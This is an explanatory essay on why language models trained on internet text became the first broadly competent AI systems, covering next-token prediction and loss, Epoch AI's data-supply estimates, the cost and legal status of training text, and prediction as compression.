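# Why Internet Text Produced General AI First

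## What does it mean to train an AI by predicting text?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next in a given passage. The leading ones are very large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Their developers first trained them on writing that people had put on the internet for other reasons. These models became the first AI systems with broad competence. A single network could translate, answer trivia questions, do simple arithmetic and write passable news articles, although it had been trained only to predict text.

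The research lab OpenAI got its general system from a static dataset in 2020, but much of the field had expected general AI to come from agents, programs that act in an environment and learn from the results. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a platform for training agents released that December, offered a thousand environments, mostly browser games, in which an agent looked at the pixels on a screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse. The aim was a single agent that could carry its experience from one environment to the next and quickly master unfamiliar ones. Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, concluded in his newsletter that the new battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets" (Clark 2016, *Issue 19*).

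DeepMind, the London lab that built the Go program AlphaGo, started from a similar view. Its business plan listed "language is intelligence expressed" among influential but mistaken hypotheses, according to *The Infinity Machine*, UX Magazine's excerpt from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book. Its founder Demis Hassabis reasoned that a machine could read all of Wikipedia and still not know what a glass weighs, because people learn about weight by picking things up. This is the problem of grounding, which means linking a symbol to the thing it stands for. Hassabis now says he misjudged it, and that language is "more inherently grounded than we thought".

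There was never a consensus, though. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reports a poll, with a questionnaire dated September 2012, that asked experts which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human professions. Respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, followed by artificial neural networks with 39.6%, large-scale datasets with 35.5%, embodied systems with 34.9% and robotics with 4.1%. Text prediction was not an option. Its absence is weak evidence of what people thought of it, since a respondent who believed in it could have chosen neural networks and datasets, but it suggests that few regarded it as a separate research programme. The agent view also survived the first successes of language models. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that an agent learning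 by trial and error to maximise a reward could acquire most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. In the paper's kitchen example, a robot rewarded only for cleanliness would learn language because overheard conversation helps it predict messes.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a model processes text, a small program splits it into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of entries. A common word such as "river" is normally one token, while a rare word such as "cyanobacteria" is split into several.

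Training then goes through the text position by position. The network receives the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then adjusts the network so that the token that actually comes next in the text would have had a higher probability. This method, called next-token prediction, is a form of self-supervised learning, which means that the correct answers come from the data itself. The Stanford lecture slides *Transformers and Large Language Models* summarize the method in a few steps: take a text, remove a word, have the network guess it, and if the guess is wrong, change the network so that it guesses better next time.

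Text prediction is attractive because nobody has to label the training data. A passage of 2,048 tokens, the most OpenAI's model GPT-3 could take in at once, provides about two thousand prediction exercises, and the text itself contains the answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that researchers had usually pretrained a network on text and then adapted it to each task with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

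The same network can also generate text. Software picks a token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text for as long as the user wants.

### Loss, and how training lowers it

Training needs a number to reduce, and that number is the loss. For text it is the average surprise per token, where "surprise" has an exact meaning. Suppose the text so far is "The ferry crossed the" and the author's next word is "river". If the model gave "river" a probability of 1/4, the surprise is

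$$-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} = 2 \text{ bits.}$$

If after some training the model gives the actual next word a probability of 1/2, the surprise is 1 bit. Each further halving of the probability adds a bit, so a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprise of 10 bits, and a word predicted with certainty has a surprise of zero. Surprise is defined with a logarithm so that it adds along a text, where probabilities multiply. For example, two words in a row with probability 1/4 have a surprise of 2 bits each, and their joint probability of 1/16 has a surprise of 4 bits.

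For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the average loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the same objective as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise instead of a loss to minimise. Papers that use natural logarithms report the loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

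To lower the loss, the software calculates for every weight how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, $\nabla L$. Each weight then takes a small step downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L,$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The effect is easiest to see at the network's last layer, which gives each token a raw score before turning the scores into probabilities. Up to a constant factor, the slope of the surprise with respect to a token's score is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if it was the right one. For "river" at 1/4 the slope is −3/4, so its score goes up. A wrong candidate at 1/8 has a slope of +1/8, so its score goes down a little. Moving "river" from 1/4 to 1/2 takes a rise of about 1.1 in its score relative to all the others. The calculus then passes the correction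 back through the earlier layers, so that the features feeding into the score change too.

Each training step improves the model only slightly. GPT-3 used a learning rate of 0.00006 and batches of up to 3.2 million tokens. It trained on 300 billion tokens, which works out to roughly a hundred thousand updates. Because every prediction uses the same weights, an adjustment that improves predictions about ferries lasts only if it doesn't make other predictions worse by a greater amount. Training therefore favours changes that improve many predictions at once.

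A model that assigned equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 15.6 bits per token. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text older than the modern internet. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits, in effect the number of equally likely words the model is left choosing between. GPT-3's loss was therefore about 4.4 bits per word, compared with about 5.2 for the best earlier model tested in the same way. On LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, its loss was about 1.6 bits. The loss on ordinary prose will not fall to zero, because writers have some choice about what to say next.

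The 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* sketches how the loss falls during training. It measures loss per character, so its figures are not comparable with those above. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. The loss falls to about 5 bits when the model matches the frequencies of letters and spaces, and to 3 or 4 bits when it learns which words exist. At around 2 bits, the sentences it generates begin to make sense.

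### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the text of a huge number of documents. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes this as predicting what comes next given the opening of a document, such as a book, a news article, a piece of code or a web forum conversation. The result, before any further training, is a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. If a user types in a question, the model may answer it or may equally produce four more questions, because a question on the internet is often part of an exam paper.

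Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that calling such a system "just" a next-word predictor confuses the target of training with what goes on inside the trained network. Evolution selected human beings for reproduction, yet a person doing long division is not thinking about reproduction. The essay also cites a study in which Anthropic researchers examined how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will end. They found that the network represents the relevant counts as positions on helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. Nobody designed that mechanism; it arose in training because it lowered the loss. The argument shows that the training objective alone is not enough to determine whether a model understands what it writes, though it does not show that any particular model does.

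The models that people use in 2026 are more than text predictors, because the network built by text prediction then goes through further stages of training. The first is supervised fine-tuning, or training on worked examples. In the open recipe that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, this stage still uses the next-token loss, but on pairs of prompts and good responses, so that the model learns to follow instructions. A second stage in that recipe trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score can come from a model of human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from a program that checks the result. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), this stage used 14 kinds of checkable task, including tool use, coding and reasoning,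 and the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 prompts before every update. The stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recounts how the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 went from worked examples to reinforcement learning, then back to worked examples that its developers had picked from the model's own best outputs, and then to reinforcement learning again.

### What counts as general competence

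General competence, as used here, means that one system can do many unrelated tasks without anyone building it separately for each one. It is a matter of degree and does not require human-level skill at any of the tasks. OpenAI's Universe announcement describes the opposite, narrow AI, which can be superhuman in one domain but cannot do anything sensible outside it. AlphaGo, for example, could beat anyone at Go, but nobody could explain the rules of another board game to it and then play that game against it.

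By this definition, GPT-3 is a reasonable historical marker. It had 175 billion weights, and Brown and colleagues tested it on over two dozen datasets without changing the weights, putting the task into the input text instead. For translation, the model received some English phrases with their French versions, then one more English phrase, and had to supply the French. The input usually had room for 10 to 100 such examples. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2% this way, ahead of the 68.0% scored by a system trained specifically for question answering that could also look up documents. It could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use a made-up word correctly after a single definition. On Natural Questions, a harder set of factual questions, it scored 29.9% against 36.6% for a specially trained model, and it did badly on some tests of inference and reading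 comprehension.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, a bug left some test material in the training data. The researchers examined the overlap, judged that it mattered little for most datasets, and marked or dropped the results where it might have mattered. Second, internet text is full of translations, quizzes and sums, so GPT-3 may have been recognising tasks from its training data instead of learning new ones on the spot. Brown and colleagues leave that open. The answer makes no difference under the definition above, because nobody had picked out those tasks or built anything for them, but it does affect how far GPT-3's competence extends beyond its training text.

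The models of late 2026 do sustained professional work. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on Universe, had not written a line of code himself in months when Ma (2026) profiled him in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) had Claude Opus 5 suggest exercises and look for errors in eight chapters of their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*.

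The question of why text produced general AI first has three parts. The first is supply. People had already put about fourteen trillion words on the internet, by Hassabis's figure, where computers could collect them. The second is what the text contains. Hassabis says he would have expected a system trained on all those words to be "pathetic", and it could have been if predicting them had required only spelling and grammar.

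The last is how much computation learning takes. In the 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that Universe came far too early, because an agent that starts by hitting keys at random almost never earns a reward and so has almost nothing to learn from. A model that predicts text gets a correction at every token. *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that, by OpenAI's estimates, GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that could play only Go. Video, games or robots might match text on one of these counts and fall short on another, so each count needs its own evidence.

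## How much text was there, and what did it cost?

People filled the internet with text while selling things, keeping blogs and publishing scientific papers, as Sebastian Mallaby remarks in an interview with UX Magazine. Text from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, was a useful by-product. At its peak in 2014, the site's users asked over 200,000 questions a month, according to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), a Chinese article on the shrinking supply of human text. A typical page held a problem, several attempted solutions, and votes and objections from other programmers. Many programmers also published their code so that others could use and correct it. Printed books took more work because somebody had to scan them.

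### From web page to training set

A crawler is a program that saves a copy of a web page and follows the page's links to other pages. Common Crawl, an archive that anyone can download, holds the results of years of crawling. By 2024 it had over 250 billion pages, counting repeat visits to the same page separately. Most open web datasets start from this archive, according to *Will we run out of data?*, a study of the supply of text by the research group Epoch AI (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024).

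When a crawler saves a forum thread about a slipping bicycle chain, it saves the whole file, including menus, layout code and scripts. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and the whole file is 10 to 20 times as large. Software extracts the question and replies, then compares them with the rest of the collection and deletes duplicates, since the same thread may appear at several addresses or on sites that copy forums.

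Quality filters come next. For the Chinese model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), developers removed pages that software had generated in batches or from templates, because training on such text can make a model's output steadily less varied. Some teams also run a language model over each page and use its perplexity, the measure of surprise described above, to decide which pages to keep. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, ordinary filters cut raw Common Crawl data to 20% of its size, and the best results came from discarding half of what remained, which left about 10%. The cyclist's thread would probably have had a better than one in ten chance of surviving, because it consists of ordinary sentences about a real problem.

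A tokenizer then turns the surviving text into roughly 1,750 tokens, at about four bytes each. Developers join short documents to fill a fixed length, which was 8,192 tokens for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from a university in Abu Dhabi. That is enough for four or five such threads. Finally, developers decide how much of each kind of text the model will see. The K2-Horizon team tried different mixes in small experiments, predicted how each would score at full scale, and settled on a mix that was largely web text.

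How much text there seems to be depends heavily on filtering. The RefinedWeb paper, which describes a dataset made by filtering and deduplicating Common Crawl, showed that carefully cleaned web pages could produce better models than curated collections. Researchers had previously assumed that a good training set needed books, papers and other edited writing, which is much scarcer than ordinary web pages.

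### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch's calculation starts with the indexed web, meaning the pages a search engine can find. Its size in tokens in year $y$ is

$$S(y) = N \times B \times T \times (1+g)^{\,y-y_0},$$

where $N$ is the number of distinct pages, $B$ the bytes of plain text per page, $T$ the tokens per byte and $g$ the yearly growth since the base year $y_0$. Google's index served as a stand-in for $N$. Villalobos and colleagues put it at about 250 billion pages, with a range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Multiplying by 7,000 bytes and dividing by 4 gives about 440 trillion tokens. The researchers gave every quantity a range and ran simulations over all of them, which produced a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

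As a check, they also estimated the supply of text from the number of people writing. They used figures from the major platforms to estimate that 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text were uploaded in 2024, scaled that to the number of internet users in other years, and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion. This total includes social media posts and other text that search engines mostly cannot reach, so it serves as an upper bound.

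The researchers adjusted the raw figure of 510 trillion tokens in two ways. They judged that developers could train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. They also allowed for repetition, because a model trained on the same text several times keeps learning from it, though less each time. They treated repetition as worth at most five times as much data. With values near the middle of both ranges, a fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion, and repetition triples that to the equivalent of about 300 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) give this as the central estimate in their summary of the revised study, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Because the estimate counts repeated text, the number of different tokens behind it is closer to 100 trillion.

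Hassabis's fourteen trillion words come to about 17.5 trillion tokens, at the usual rate of 0.8 English words per token. That is about a thirtieth of Epoch's figure for the indexed web, but close to the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. His figure therefore seems to describe a model's training data better than the whole internet. If anything, this helps his argument, because a small selection from the web was enough.

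The forecast compares this stock with the growth of training sets, which had been getting about 2.4 times larger every year since 2010. Because no trend of that kind can go on forever, half the weight goes to a second projection based on computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and a given amount of computation goes furthest with about 20 tokens per weight. If $C$ is the total number of operations, the best dataset size is therefore

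$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}.$$

A training run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the usable stock of text Epoch projects for the late 2020s. Epoch expected a run of that size in 2028, and its 80% interval for when a single model would train on the entire stock was 2026 to 2032. The date would be earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run. It would be 2027 with five times the usual ratio of tokens to weights, and 2025 with a hundred times.

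Epoch's earlier estimate is a reason for caution. In the 2022 version of the study, Epoch predicted that high-quality text would be fully used by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, half from the web and half from curated sources. The results on filtered web pages raised that figure fivefold, and the results on repetition raised it by another factor of two to five. Very little of the change came from new writing. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, that data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year. The estimate depends heavily on what text developers consider usable, and that may change again.

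### What recent models used

Several developers publish the size of their training sets. *DeepSeek-V4* and *K2-Horizon* give this figure, as do *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from two South Korean developers.

| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | 15.5 | |
| *Kimi K2.5* | about 15 | text and images, on top of Kimi K2's training |
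| *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro version | 33 | from a corpus of more than 32 trillion |
| *Motif 3* | 12.5 | more than 15 as other tokenizers would count it |
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | about 8 | 73% to 90% English, depending on the stage |
| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | 15.1 | four smaller models share a corpus of 22 trillion |

The largest of these training sets is about a ninth of Epoch's central estimate, or about a third of the distinct tokens that estimate is based on. Training sets have also grown more slowly than the old trend of 2.4 times a year, which would have taken them from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 86 trillion in 2026. No published figure suggests that a model is about to use the whole stock, so the early end of Epoch's interval looks unlikely, at least for developers who disclose their data. OpenAI and Google did not disclose the dataset sizes of GPT-4 and Gemini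 Ultra, and a developer that doesn't disclose its data could be closer to using the whole stock.

Some models were also trained on less human writing than these figures suggest. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's tokens are synthetic, meaning that models or programs produced them. The remaining 12 trillion or so tokens in the shared corpus came from other sources.

The supply is very uneven across languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content. If the same share holds for tokens, the indexed web has about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese, and perhaps 1.3 trillion after filtering. The filtered amount is far too little for a 2026 model but over four times what GPT-3 trained on. More than one language therefore had as much text as the first general models used, although English had much more available for training larger ones.

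### The price of writing it from scratch

Developers paid almost nothing for most of this text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write the same number of words for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

The assumptions are deliberately low. A writer produces 30 words a minute, which is a slow typing speed but leaves no time for thinking, research or correction. The wage is $3.85 an hour, the median of the legal minimum wages in 167 countries. An hour's work yields 1,800 words, so each word costs about a fifth of a cent and a 70,000-word novel costs about $150.

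DeepSeek-V3, for example, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Kili Technology, an AI training data company. At 0.8 words per token, that is about 11.8 trillion words. Writing them would take 6.6 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for about 3.3 million people, and would cost about $25 billion in wages.

Kandpal and Raffel report that the data for the 64 models would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. Their ratio for GPT-4 is 300, but their ratio for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000, well outside that range. The DeepSeek ratio is so high mainly because the training was cheap. Dividing the $25 billion wage bill by 6,000 implies a training run that cost only a few million dollars. The wage bill is therefore more informative than the ratio, which would rise if chips became cheaper, even if the text stayed the same.

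The $25 billion figure is far too low for good writing. The same method prices the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing. The figure is too high in another respect, because a buyer paying by the word would commission less text than the web contains and choose the subjects carefully, rather than order thousands of near-identical product descriptions. It also doesn't measure what developers owe, since most of the writers had already got what they wanted from writing, whether that was a sale, an answer or an audience.

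The experiment would have been very unlikely without free text. By the same method, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have cost about half a billion dollars in 2020, when much of the field expected general AI to come from somewhere else. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, comparable to the text in Common Crawl, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Even now, large companies could not easily afford to pay people to write their training text. Kandpal and Raffel compared the estimated wages for writing ten developers' training sets with each developer's annual revenue, and for three of them the wages were higher.

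### Was the internet like coal?

Hassabis compares the internet to coal. He asked Mallaby what the industrial revolution would have been if someone had invented the steam engine but there had been no coal in the ground. UX Magazine's *The Data Wasn't Meant for This* develops the comparison and concludes that modern AI arrived mainly by coincidence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has likewise called data the fossil fuel of AI.

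The comparison with coal fits because people didn't write forum posts to train neural networks, just as coal didn't form to power engines. It also fits the pace of supply, since the web grows by a few percent a year while training sets have more than doubled. Go lacked a comparable supply of existing data. Mallaby says strong players had not recorded enough games to train a really good program, so DeepMind's systems had to produce their own data by playing against themselves.

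In other ways, text is unlike coal. Burning coal destroys it, but a thousand developers can each train on the same web page several times. Burning coal doesn't affect how fast new coal forms, whereas AI may well reduce the supply of new writing. 爱范儿 reports that within two years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, new questions on Stack Overflow had fallen to under 50,000 a month because programmers were asking the AI instead. ChatGPT is probably not the only cause, but it was drawing users away from a site whose answers had helped to train its models.

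The most serious problem with comparing web text to coal is that coal has no author. A forum answer belongs to the person who wrote it, and copyright protects it automatically, even if the writer never expected to be paid. Calling the web a natural deposit makes it seem to belong to whoever digs it up, though even mining companies usually had to pay the landowner. Kandpal and Raffel set out a reasonable defence of AI developers before disagreeing with it. A software engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language and later earns a promotion does not owe the blogger a share of the raise, and a model could be said to learn in the same way. But the engineer is one reader, while an AI developer copies billions of pages and may sell a product that competes with the people who wrote them.

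### Permission as part of the price

Courts in the United States began to rule on this in 2025. Much depends on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in February, a judge rejected the defence for a company that had used a publisher's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. The tool did not generate text, so the ruling gave little guidance on language models. In June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, and that Anthropic could buy printed books, cut them up and scan them. He also held that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

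Two days after Alsup's decision, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but on the narrower ground that the writers suing Meta had brought too little evidence that its models would harm their sales. Chhabria wrote that in many cases training without permission would be illegal, because a flood of machine-written books could ruin the market for human ones. Both rulings came from individual trial judges and do not bind other courts. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI that November because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them.

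Alsup's distinction between bought and pirated books gives developers a strong reason to buy. By July 2026 AI companies were ordering used books in lots of 1,000 to 1 million, and booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report on the trade. The price of a book's text depends heavily on how a developer gets it. A used copy may cost a few dollars, Kandpal and Raffel's typist would charge $150 for a novel, and the settlement came to $3,000 a title. The settlement was paid to avoid a trial over piracy, so it is a poor guide to what a licence would cost.

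Website owners can also try to keep crawlers out. The traditional method is robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers a site does not want but cannot block them. Kandpal and Raffel report that a growing number of sites use it against AI developers, and cite evidence that crawlers routinely ignore it. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also started testing a system that lets a site charge a crawler for each page. Those charges could add up. 爱范儿 reports that AI systems now visit websites more often than people do, and Cloudflare expects their traffic to be 1,000 times human traffic in five years.

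Other owners sell access by contract. Reddit, *The Atlantic*, Vox Media and the publisher Wiley have made licensing agreements with AI developers, and Quach reports that such deals are worth millions of dollars a year. The current cost of a whole training set is hard to establish. DeepSeek says it trains on public internet data and data licensed from third parties, but The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out that DeepSeek's V4 paper names neither the datasets nor the licensors. OpenAI had collected the text for GPT-3 by 2020, before most of these blocks, fees and contracts existed. A new laboratory that wanted the same pages today would have to negotiate for some of them and do without others.

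## Why does predicting text teach more than grammar?

A network can greatly reduce its loss by learning spelling and common phrases. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that knowing which words exist and which tend to appear together brings the loss to a little under 3 bits per character. Further reductions are harder, and most of the remaining loss comes from words that depend on what the passage is about. The argument that a network should learn facts and reasoning from those words rests on a result from information theory that predicting a text well and compressing it are the same task.

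### Prediction as compression

Suppose two people have identical copies of a language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. They can use arithmetic coding, a method that turns the text into a single number between 0 and 1. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first words, giving each a share equal to the probability the model assigns it. The sender keeps the share of the actual first word, divides it among the possible second words in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. If the first word had a probability of 1/4 and the second 1/2, the interval is 1/8 wide after two words. The sender then transmits any number inside the final interval. The receiver makes the same divisions with the other copy of the model and recovers each word by finding the share that contains the number.

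A narrow interval takes more binary digits to pin down than a wide one, and a width of 1/8 takes about 3. The final width is the product of all the probabilities, so the message for a text of $T$ tokens has a length of about

$$-\log_2 \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \text{ bits.}$$

The right-hand side is the total surprise, which is the loss multiplied by the number of tokens. Arithmetic coding adds at most two bits to this total, however long the text is. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that the standard way of training language models already trains them for maximum compression. A compressor can also be used to make predictions. If adding a word makes the compressed file $k$ bits longer, one can treat $2^{-k}$ as the probability of that word. The researchers used gzip, an ordinary file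 compressor, to complete partial photographs in this way, though the results were very noisy.

The obvious way to cheat is to store the text inside the model. The message would then be almost empty, but the receiver would need a model as big as the text, so a fair count adds the size of the model to the length of the message. Delétang and colleagues did this for the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. Gzip reduced the file to 32.3% of its size. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, reduced it to 8.3%, but the weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the total came to 140 times the original file. With a model that large, the total can be smaller than the original only if there is far more text to compress.

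Training sets are too large for a network to memorise in full. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 7 billion weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes, and it learned from 2 trillion tokens, or about 8,000 gigabytes of text. It compressed the Wikipedia file to 8.9% of its original size. At that rate, its training text would fill about 700 gigabytes, fifty times the size of its weights. A network can memorise some passages, as the Munich case over song lyrics showed, but it has no room for the rest. To predict those, it needs something much shorter than the text, such as rules and facts that each help with many passages.

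Addition shows how predicting text could teach more than grammar. A table of every sum of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, and for six-digit numbers it has 810 billion, but the procedure for carrying digits stays the same. *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that a network may start by memorising sums, because a small table is easy to learn, and that it learns the procedure instead once the training text contains more sums than it can store.

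The message can also be sent without the weights. The receiver can start with an untrained network and train it on the text as it arrives, exactly as the sender does. The sender then sends only the training program and the coded text, whose length is the total loss over all of training. A network that learns a regularity sooner therefore produces a shorter message.

None of this guarantees that training will find the regularities people care about. The same essay calls the argument "logically impeccable" but says it long seemed unconvincing, because a model might need more text than exists or might use all its capacity on surface detail. The argument describes what an excellent compressor would have to contain, but only experiments can show whether a real network learns it.

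One piece of evidence is that models trained on text can compress other kinds of data. Delétang and colleagues gave Chinchilla small grey patches of photographs and short pieces of recorded speech, both as strings of bytes. In the paper's results table, it reduced the images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%. (The abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%.) PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Small networks that the researchers trained only on Wikipedia made the images larger. Chinchilla's training text may have contained a few images or recordings written out as characters, but the researchers think this unlikely. Besides English grammar, the model seems to have learned general ways of finding patterns in the data it is given.

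### How predictable is English?

People are also good at predicting text. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon described an experiment in which a reader guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, learning the right answer after each guess. The reader got 89 of the 129 letters and spaces right. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the sentence could continue in several ways.

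Shannon then imagined that the reader had an identical twin who would always make the same guesses. The twin could reconstruct the whole passage if sent only the letters the reader got wrong and a dash for each correct guess. The twin does the same job as the receiver's copy of the language model.

To turn guesses into bits, Shannon had the reader keep guessing each letter until it was right. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that took $i$ guesses, then the information per letter, $H$, lies between two bounds:

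$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1}) \log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i \log_2 q_i.$$

The upper bound is the information in the list of guess numbers, ignoring their order. The text can't contain more than that, because the guesser's identical twin, who would make the same guesses, could rebuild it from the list. The lower bound is the least information the text could contain given how often each guess number occurs. Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, but estimated from rough calculations that it would also hold for people.

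In the test, a reader guessed the next letter in a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With no context, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. The reader's first guess was right 60% of the time with 14 letters of context and 80% of the time with 100. The upper bound on entropy was 2.1 bits per letter with 14 letters of context and 1.3 with 100, where the lower bound was 0.6. Letter frequencies alone give about 4 bits. The samples were few and the figures uneven, but the gain from 14 letters to 100 is large. Fourteen letters are enough to show the beginning of a word and often its part of speech, so much of the gain beyond that probably came from knowing what the sentence was about.

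Programs took a long time to catch up. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes a 1996 result of 1.46 bits per character from a program that counted sequences of letters. Chinchilla's 8.3% is 0.66 bits per byte, near the bottom of Shannon's range. This doesn't show that Chinchilla predicts text better than Shannon's reader, because the Wikipedia file is full of repetitive markup and Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

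### What the next word can depend on

Some predictions need only grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", because it agrees with "keys", not the nearer word "cabinet". To predict what follows "The capital of Mongolia is", the network needs a fact. On a receipt with items at 14.50 and 8.75, the number after "Total" is 23.25, and a network that can't add has to spread its probability over many amounts.

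Predicting the text of a detective story may require more than grammar. Suppose the inspector names one of eight suspects as the murderer in the last chapter. A model that considers all eight equally likely has a loss of 3 bits on the name, while a model that has combined the clues well enough to give the right name a probability of 90% has a loss of only 0.15 bits. But if the novel is 70,000 words long, the difference averages about 0.00003 bits per token. Even confusing "he" and "she" at random would add less than 0.02 bits per character to the loss, by the essay's estimate. So if a network learns to reason because reasoning lowers the loss, it learns from a very weak signal.

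Keeping track of who knew what, and when, helps a network predict court judgments, family letters and the minutes of meetings, so corrections from many texts together strengthen that ability. Corrections from easy words shrink as the network predicts them better, because the slope of the error with respect to a word's score approaches zero. Late in training, the corrections come mostly from words the network still predicts poorly.

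Some words will always be hard to predict, because a writer may have chosen one name over another for no particular reason. A network could predict others without deduction. It could learn who the murderer is in a famous novel from online reviews that give away the ending, and it could also learn that the murderer is rarely the first person the police suspect. Correctly naming the murderer in a well-known book is therefore weak evidence of deduction, and an unpublished story would be a much better test.

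### Structure at every scale

If text contained only spelling and grammar, a network would learn both and stop improving. Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024), in *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, measured how far the structure of text extends. They used a large Google language model to calculate how surprising each token was in the first 2,048 tokens (about eight pages) of long documents. They then kept a running total of how far each token's surprise was above or below the average, and looked at how widely that total fluctuated.

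When the numbers in a series are unrelated, their running total drifts about 10 times as far over a stretch 100 times as long. That is 100 to the power of 0.5, and the exponent is called the Hurst parameter. For text it was about 0.70, so the total drifts about 25 times as far. Surprising passages come in clusters, and earlier pages affect later ones. Computer code scored highest, at 0.79, and Wikipedia scored 0.74. A collection of mathematics exercises scored exactly 0.50, because each document was a list of unrelated questions.

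The researchers also found that the ups and downs look statistically similar at the scale of clauses, paragraphs and pages. They suggest that this helps a network learn because patterns from short passages carry over to long ones, and because a table of short word sequences isn't enough to predict well when the next word may depend on the direction of a whole argument. Their measurements do not test this hypothesis directly. River flows and internet traffic also have long-range structure, with Hurst parameters of about 0.75, but we would not expect a network trained on river flows to write essays. Long-range structure is probably necessary, but what the structure is about also matters.

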